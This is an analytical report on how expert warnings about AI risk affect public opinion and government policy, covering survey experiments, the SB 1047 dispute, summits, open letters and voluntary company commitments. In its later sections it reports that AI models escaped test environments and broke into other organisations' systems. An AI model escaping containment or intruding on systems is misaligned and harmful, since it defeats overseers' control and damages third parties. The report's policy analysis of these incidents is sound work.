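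News coverage can also undo the effect. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading sceptical organisations' claims, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. An article that presents LeCun and Hinton as opposing sides might well do the same, although experts really do disagree about AI.

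The climate results are more encouraging about polarisation. The message moved right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists more than it moved others, probably because their estimates started lower.

### Experiments with AI warnings

There are far fewer experiments on AI warnings, and the ones described here test headlines, arguments and campaign messages. None isolates the effect of telling people how many experts agree, so the gateway model's predictions for AI are mostly extrapolated from climate research.

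The largest study is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

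The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. So a few alarming headlines can make people somewhat more worried, at least in the few minutes after reading them.

It is less clear that people respond to the content of an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal test that included a dummy argument. The dummy had the same introduction as the other arguments, about how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim after that was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, although it was third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. Some apparent persuasion in such tests may therefore be a response to the introduction,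 or politeness towards the researcher.

A talk gives people more time to consider the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk after a Harvard event, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, estimates moved only downwards. The 60% was probably nine people, because the paper gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for that result, which is 2⁹. The study had no control group, and one of its authors had co-written the book discussed at the event.

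Campaigners are more interested in which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, from the Centre for Future Generations, summarises the study and reports that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in getting the ranking right. However, the ranking doesn't measure how serious each risk is.

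The newest work is qualitative. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in favour of safety rules worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how large an effect is, and these met within weeks of news of the hack. Even so, the result suggests that a warning of catastrophe may work better at the end of a story than as a single sentence on its own.

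The experiments also don't capture how people interpret a probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To anyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who hears the warning this way would not ask what share of experts agree with it.

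### The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings do work. On 31 March 2023, a few days after the pause letter came out, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They supported some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also listed harms that the letter had ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

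They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes it sound as if the machine will do the harm, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted artists, gig workers and migrants to have a say in the rules. Later that year, *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint about distraction, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Some AI experts share this complaint. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* answered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

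If the objection is right about the public, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and mostly found no such effect. In their first study, the extinction headlines slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the second, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third, which had 4,800 participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. Given the third study's figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

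One dip in three studies is not surprising, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if every effect were zero. Throughout, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

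The experiments can't settle whether extinction warnings distract legislators from other AI risks. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a committee that spends a hearing on extinction can't spend the same hearing on biased hiring software. The Center for AI Safety also wanted to change what people could say without looking eccentric, which depends on what politicians think others believe. An experiment that shows headlines to isolated individuals doesn't measure this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

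*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. This warning does not show that policymakers had been distracted. A researcher could look for evidence by counting hearings, bills and research grants on extreme risks and on more immediate issues before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. But it would be hard to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had made every AI issue more prominent a few months earlier.

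The same difficulty affects a version of the objection in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in investment and faster development then made people worry about extinction. It does concede that technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

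### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Researchers considering signing a public warning may fear losing the public's trust. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy has this effect. They showed American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

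Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants trusted Wilson about as much when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or even made one specific recommendation. They became more suspicious only when he supported building new nuclear power plants. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked. Participants also read only one post by a stranger, so the study doesn't show what happens to trust in a well-known scientist who campaigns for years.

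Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss of trust. *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and told a random half about the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that it was well informed rose by only 0.11.

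The distrust affected where people looked for information. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, from a choice of sources. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for an article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *Nature* gained almost nothing from the endorsement, which had no clear effect on anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

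Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's result with Donner's idea that advocacy lies on a continuum. The more a scientist's message depends on value judgements and a personal worldview, the greater the risk to her credibility, and telling people how to vote is near the high-risk end. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Zhang used a famous journal, while Kotcher used an unknown individual, and Zhang's participants read about an intensely partisan election. Trust also fell most among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement, so surprise may explain part of the loss.

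Under either explanation, a statement about AI should reduce trust in its signers less if readers don't associate it with one party. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the superintelligence statement, which may help protect trust in the scientists who also signed, even though neither adds expertise. Demanding a particular policy, such as the pause, is riskier than a general call to take extinction seriously, much as backing nuclear plants was riskier for Wilson than urging action.

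### Issue advocates and honest brokers

When scientists take sides, they may affect which options others consider, as well as their own credibility. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice by arguing for one course of action, from an honest broker, who sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. He also described a pure scientist, who stays out of policy, and a science arbiter, who answers policymakers' factual questions.

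Pielke thought the right role for scientists depends on the kind of dispute. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the room wants to survive, so they mostly need to know where it is heading. In a dispute over abortion, people want different things, and more information won't make them agree. The gateway model's last step is weak partly because climate policy is unlike the tornado case. People who accept the same facts still disagree about costs, fairness and the role of government. AI policy is harder because experts also disagree about the facts.

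Kotcher's result suggests that the public doesn't lose trust in scientists simply because they leave the honest broker's role. People trusted Wilson about as much when he recommended a policy, as an issue advocate does, as when he discussed policy options, which was the closest he came to being an honest broker. The exception was when he recommended nuclear power. *Nature* went further by asking readers to choose a candidate, which meant rejecting his opponent and everything else that opponent stood for.

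Pielke accepted issue advocacy as legitimate in a democracy. He objected more to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist presents a policy preference as though it followed from the science. Signers of the pause letter were open about what they wanted, so this criticism hardly applies to them. It would apply to someone who cited a survey about the probability of extinction as proof that researchers want a ban.

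His other worry was that if a field is full of advocates, policymakers have nobody to ask about the alternatives. Credibility experiments don't measure this effect. Some of the public seems to want scientists to give advice but stay out of politics. *An anchor in troubled times* found that in April 2020, 81% of Germans surveyed thought political decisions about the pandemic should be based on science, but they were more divided on whether scientists should get involved in politics.

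Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policy, but he also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A legislator who opposes the prohibition might trust the report less because of his signature, much as Trump supporters turned down *Nature*'s articles on vaccines. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s political endorsement reduced trust in American scientists only about 15% to 25% as much as it reduced trust in the journal, which suggests that most people don't hold an endorsement against the whole profession. Bengio's signature could affect trust in the report more, because a report is much more closely tied to its chair than American scientists are to a British journal.

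## What governments did after the statements

Since 2023, governments have held summits on AI, written laws and set up institutes, and the organisers of expert warnings have sometimes taken credit. But officials were already working on AI before the best-known statements came out, and they had other reasons to continue, such as ChatGPT's popularity and, in 2026, AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers. A statement influenced policy only if, without it, a government would have acted later, differently or not at all.

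### How to trace influence

The most useful evidence that a statement influenced a government is an official text that cites it, because the citation shows that somebody in government had read it. But the statement may still not have affected the decision. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials use research, observed in 1979 that politicians often make up their minds on other grounds and then use research as ammunition. An official's own account of a decision can help, though ministers usually prefer to say they listened to scientists rather than lobbyists. Campaigners' accounts deserve more suspicion, because campaigners need to show their supporters results.

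Two days after the pause letter came out, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary block on ChatGPT, but its reasons came from privacy law. They included a recent leak of users' data and the lack of a legal basis for training the model on personal information.

When a government had other reasons to act, the date of its action is usually poor evidence that a statement influenced it. A quotation from the statement could be stronger evidence. In an invented example, a reader first thinks there is a 25% chance that a statement moved a government, and then learns that the government acted within two months. If the government had a 60% chance of acting that soon under the statement's influence and a 40% chance otherwise, the reader's estimate should rise to about 33%. If ministers moved by a statement quote it half the time and other ministers quote it a tenth of the time, a quotation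 alone would raise the estimate from 25% to about 63%.

Those other reasons can be hard to rule out. Politicians also respond to voters, and the Center for AI Safety cited a poll, taken before its statement on extinction, in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Films may influence politicians too. Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the president had found plenty more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

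### Brussels in 2023

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with their own open letter. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The twelve disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but shared its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They didn't endorse a pause. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit.

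The two letters are clearly linked, since one is a reply to the other. It is much less clear that the pause letter led to the rules, because Benifei and Tudorache had already circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI in mid-March, before the letter came out. The letter may have strengthened their position with colleagues. No government imposed a moratorium.

Officials were already dealing with AI when the extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023. At the start of that month, CTV News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* reported that European lawmakers were speeding up their negotiations and that the White House had called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mukherjee's *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* reported that American and European officials were meeting in Sweden on the day of the statement and expected to discuss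 AI regulation, and that von der Leyen was due to see Sam Altman two days later.

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the IPCC, and said that the Commission would ask companies to apply the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the law took effect. The statement can't have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. It is more likely to have influenced the panel proposal, which was newer and came straight after the quotation.

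### The road to Bletchley

At first glance, Britain seems to be the strongest case of a government responding to the statements. On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the public that the government was looking very carefully at reports of existential risk. A week later, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, he quoted the statement in full and argued that leaders had to take such risks seriously when so many AI developers warned of them.

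The official documents also show that the British government had announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, before either statement. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later. When Sunak announced the summit, his office cited that meeting and talks with other G7 leaders in Japan.

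Sunak may therefore have got the idea for the summit from private conversations with some of the people who then signed in public. The signatures are less likely to have prompted it, since officials would have had to plan it within about a week. They probably made the subject easier to raise with other governments, and Sunak quoted the statement in his speech.

At the end of the summit, 28 countries and the EU issued a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but didn't use the word "extinction". A year earlier, even "catastrophic" would have been surprising in a text that both China and the United States had agreed to. Expert warnings in general, public and private, surely contributed to this change.

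### What SB 1047 would have required

In California, experts wrote to politicians about a bill that set specific duties and penalties, and the governor explained his decision in writing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill, SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act), in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means that they helped to write and promote it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which less than a year earlier had organised a one-sentence statement that deliberately proposed no policies. Another was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that had joined the Future of Life Institute in an October 2023 letter calling for three specific American policies.

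The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered certain modified versions of these models if the modification cost more than $10 million. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary.

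Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight also counted, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them.

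From 2026, developers would have needed a yearly independent audit. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

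Much of this resembled the safety frameworks that several developers had already promised to follow. The main difference was that the attorney general could have sued them.

### The letters for and against the bill

In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it had no licensing scheme and relied on companies to assess their own risks. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

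Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, an image collection that helped start the modern AI boom, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would damage American AI. She thought developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on such models. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng also opposed the bill, as did University of California faculty and students in an open letter. Supporters replied that a developer who had taken reasonable care would not be liable. This was true, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model that anyone could download and alter.

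Critics found commercial interests on both sides. Li had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tested AI systems and might have gained from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake during the dispute.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said that Congress should regulate such risks and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, which contained no requirements for their companies. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several, including dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Elon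 Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

Politicians were also split. The state senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and both houses approved the final one by wide margins. But eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted evidence-based rules that could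 adapt as the technology changed. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The point about small models has some merit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing power. But it supports a wider law or a different threshold, and Newsom asked for neither. The complaint about settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether a hospital or a homework website runs it.

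Newsom's message doesn't show whose letters, if any, persuaded him. Two weeks earlier, he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on open source. The companies, the members of Congress and Li had all made that argument. The clearest sign of an expert's influence is that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that Li would help California develop a better approach. She and two other scholars then led a report that shaped a narrower law, which he signed a year later.

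Hinton and Bengio had a more precise request than in 2023 and more ways to press for it, but they still did not get it. Once a warning is written into a bill, the bill's opponents can also find distinguished experts, and a governor can choose which experts to consult.

### An Australian institute

In Australia, the experts got part of what they wanted. In March 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a statement asking the next government for a national AI safety institute and an AI act, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025). After the election, the group sent it to Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, on his first day in the job, according to EIN Presswire's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025). In November the government announced the institute. Greg Sadler, the group's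 spokesman, said this would not have happened without the hundreds of people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted members of parliament.

His claim appears in the campaign's own press release, EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), which also mentions other supporters, including the Business Council of Australia. Another, older cause was Australia's promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create or expand such an institute. The campaigners said Australia was the only signatory that had not done so.

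The experts had asked the government to keep a promise, which is easier than asking for a new policy. Their letter probably made further delay more embarrassing. They had less success with the AI act, which the government had not promised. In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws for now, though it has since planned legislation for 2027, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*.

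### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, six months after the Australian letter, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and eight former heads of state and ministers, according to CoinGeek's *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*. They asked every government for a treaty-like agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The red lines would build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

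*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) lists some of the examples the signers gave, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human intervention. The signers left the final list to governments and suggested several routes to a binding treaty. Jackson notes that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, and thinks this is because the call demanded binding rules. But Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, did sign it, as well as the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction.

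Two days after Ressa's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. Without American agreement, red lines would not cover most of the companies that could cross them.

The UN created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but the General Assembly had approved both in August 2025, a month before the call, and neither can forbid anything. A year later, about three months before the signers' deadline, the G7's ministers were still discussing whether to set up a body to test models.

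### From the superintelligence statement to a bill in Congress

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 named no government or parliament, so no official had to answer it, and no country adopted the prohibition it called for. The political mood was also against it. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that warnings about existential risk had largely faded from the headlines as the Trump administration took office and countries including Canada turned to AI's economic benefits. Bengio and Hinton were still issuing warnings, but governments had become less interested in listening, which suggests that politics influences governments more than the number of signatures does.

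In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill close to what the signers had demanded. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

The bill borrows the statement's central idea, but much happened in the eleven months between them. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Shortly before the bill, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. When Sanders defended his position in November, he cited Hinton, who estimates a 10-20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Representative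 Yassamin Ansari, who also wanted a ban, asked how many more of the industry's scientists and engineers would have to issue warnings. Their remarks are good evidence that experts' warnings together give legislators arguments, but poor evidence of any single statement's influence.

President Trump dismissed growing calls for regulation as the product of a conspiracy, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He also said he would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If that usage spreads, voters may struggle to tell what the bill would ban.

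### The October 2026 letter on containment

On 13 October 2026 a group of AI and cybersecurity researchers published an open letter about a security breach in July. Two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. The damage seems to have been limited, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warned that models' capabilities are improving much faster than computer security.

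The signers made three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt high-assurance containment and, at first, air-gap these models (disconnect them from the internet) by default. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safer ways to give models outside access and keep a record of containment failures. Incidents "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

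David Lie, a signer at the University of Toronto, said that he and his colleagues had drafted the text after talking to people in both AI and security, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). This probably helps explain why the text is so specific. The signers attributed the break-ins partly to unpredictable behaviour by the models and partly to bad security. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* gives the English phrase as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) translated this into Spanish as irresponsible negligence, which sounds more like a legal accusation.

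News reports gave very different numbers of signatures. The list kept growing, and reporters counted at different times.

| Count | Reported by |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | AFP, in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* |
| 350, from 31 countries | ABC News Australia, as relayed by UA.News |
| 463, from 34 countries | dpa-AFX |
| 499, by 19 October | InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) |

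Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that the signers considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The three recommendations don't mention voluntary commitments, but the demand for compulsory reporting implies that the signers wouldn't leave disclosure to each company's discretion. Reuters' summary is therefore a reasonable interpretation. Still, quoting the demand is safer than claiming that nearly 500 people judged the voluntary accord that six companies had signed at the White House in September.

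LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. The signers would agree with much of that. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who did sign, thought disconnecting the test environment could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. He compared the proposed register to independent investigations of air accidents, which help a whole industry learn from one company's mistake.

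Infobae notes that the signers did not specify who would run the proposed body, who would pay for it, or how it would make companies report. Air-gapping would also prevent AI agents from doing many of the tasks companies sell them for, because those tasks require the internet. The signers therefore treated it as a starting point, and InfoCom reports that they called finding the right balance between access and security a major challenge.

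### Two replies that came before the letter

News coverage reported the letter alongside remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Both had spoken before the letter came out, so neither was responding to it.

Virkkunen told Reuters on the Friday before publication that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, though in August she had called loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). The Commission also had legal powers, and it sent safety questions and guidance on how outside evaluations should work to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. But the AI Act applies to companies that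 do business in the EU, and it doesn't create the worldwide register the signers wanted.

Solomon's position was closer to theirs. In mid-September, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called for an international body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. On 22 September, Solomon said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers. It would evaluate models before release, and he also had incident reporting in mind. When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic legislation and $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

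Scientists can also influence a government through private advice. Bengio doesn't need a letter to reach Canadian ministers, who fund his non-profit, LawZero. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* notes that the signers also included Gillian Hadfield, whom Carney had just appointed to his AI advisory council, and the two researchers who lead the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. If Canada does set up the board, these people's private advice may have mattered more than their signatures, though it will be hard to separate the effects of the two.

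The July attack is the most obvious common cause. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a ready-made proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. The attack supplied the problem, and the 2024 *Science* paper had already proposed that regulators require incident reports. The political mood had become more favourable in Ottawa and Brussels but not in Washington, where the administration still opposed binding rules. By November, American politicians who cited scientists were arguing for a ban on superintelligence, a far bigger demand than a register of containment failures.

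The table rates the documented link between each request and what followed. A strong rating means officials cited or answered the text, not that the text changed their decision.

| Request | Addressee | What followed | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023: a six-month pause, or a moratorium | AI labs and governments | No pause; twelve members of the European Parliament promised rules for foundation models | Strong for the reply; weak for the rules, which were already in draft |
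| Extinction statement, 2023: make the risk a global priority | Nobody in particular | Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted it; Britain held a summit | Strong for the speeches; weak for the summit |
| Letters for SB 1047, 2024: sign the bill | California's leaders | The legislature passed it; Newsom vetoed it | Not applicable, as Newsom refused |
| Letters against SB 1047, 2024: stop the bill | California's leaders and the public | Veto; Newsom appointed Li as an adviser | Moderate |
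| Australian statement, 2025: an institute and an AI act | The next government | An institute, but no AI act | Weak to moderate, because of the earlier Seoul promise |
| Red lines call, 2025: an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | All governments | The United States rejected centralised global control | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025: a prohibition | Nobody in particular | A bill in Congress eleven months later | Weak; the aim is similar, but there were several other causes |
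| Containment letter, 2026: air-gapping, an international body and incident reports | AI developers and governments | Canada and the EU had stated their positions beforehand | None |

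## Why companies make voluntary commitments and what holds them to their word

The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have asked developers for promises. Biden announced one set at the White House in July 2023, and Trump announced another in September 2026. Companies from several countries made a more demanding set at the Seoul summit in May 2024. No regulator can fine a company simply for breaking one of these promises, so whether a company keeps its word depends largely on what it gains from the promise and what it would lose by breaking it.

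### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies agreed to eight commitments on 21 July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

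The verbs in the commitments vary a good deal in strength. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming", or having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They agreed to test, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack or copy itself. They also promised to "publicly report" what their models can and can't do. But they promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers, and to "prioritize" research on risks to society. The details under a heading are sometimes firmer than the heading itself. Under "work toward", for example, each company agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, which an outsider could check.

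One promise was easy to make because it matched what the companies already wanted. They agreed to "invest in" protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to treat them as core intellectual property. A company that has spent a fortune on training a model has good reason to stop rivals from stealing it, even without a request from the president.

The scope is less clear. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, this covers most of the leading models released since. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, these commitments don't cover the second-best model. The examples favour the first reading, but the text gives no way to measure overall power. The watermarking promise also has a gap, because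 it applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark. A company that is slow to develop one can release unmarked systems in the meantime.

Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The Associated Press noted in an article carried by Fortune (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

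### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

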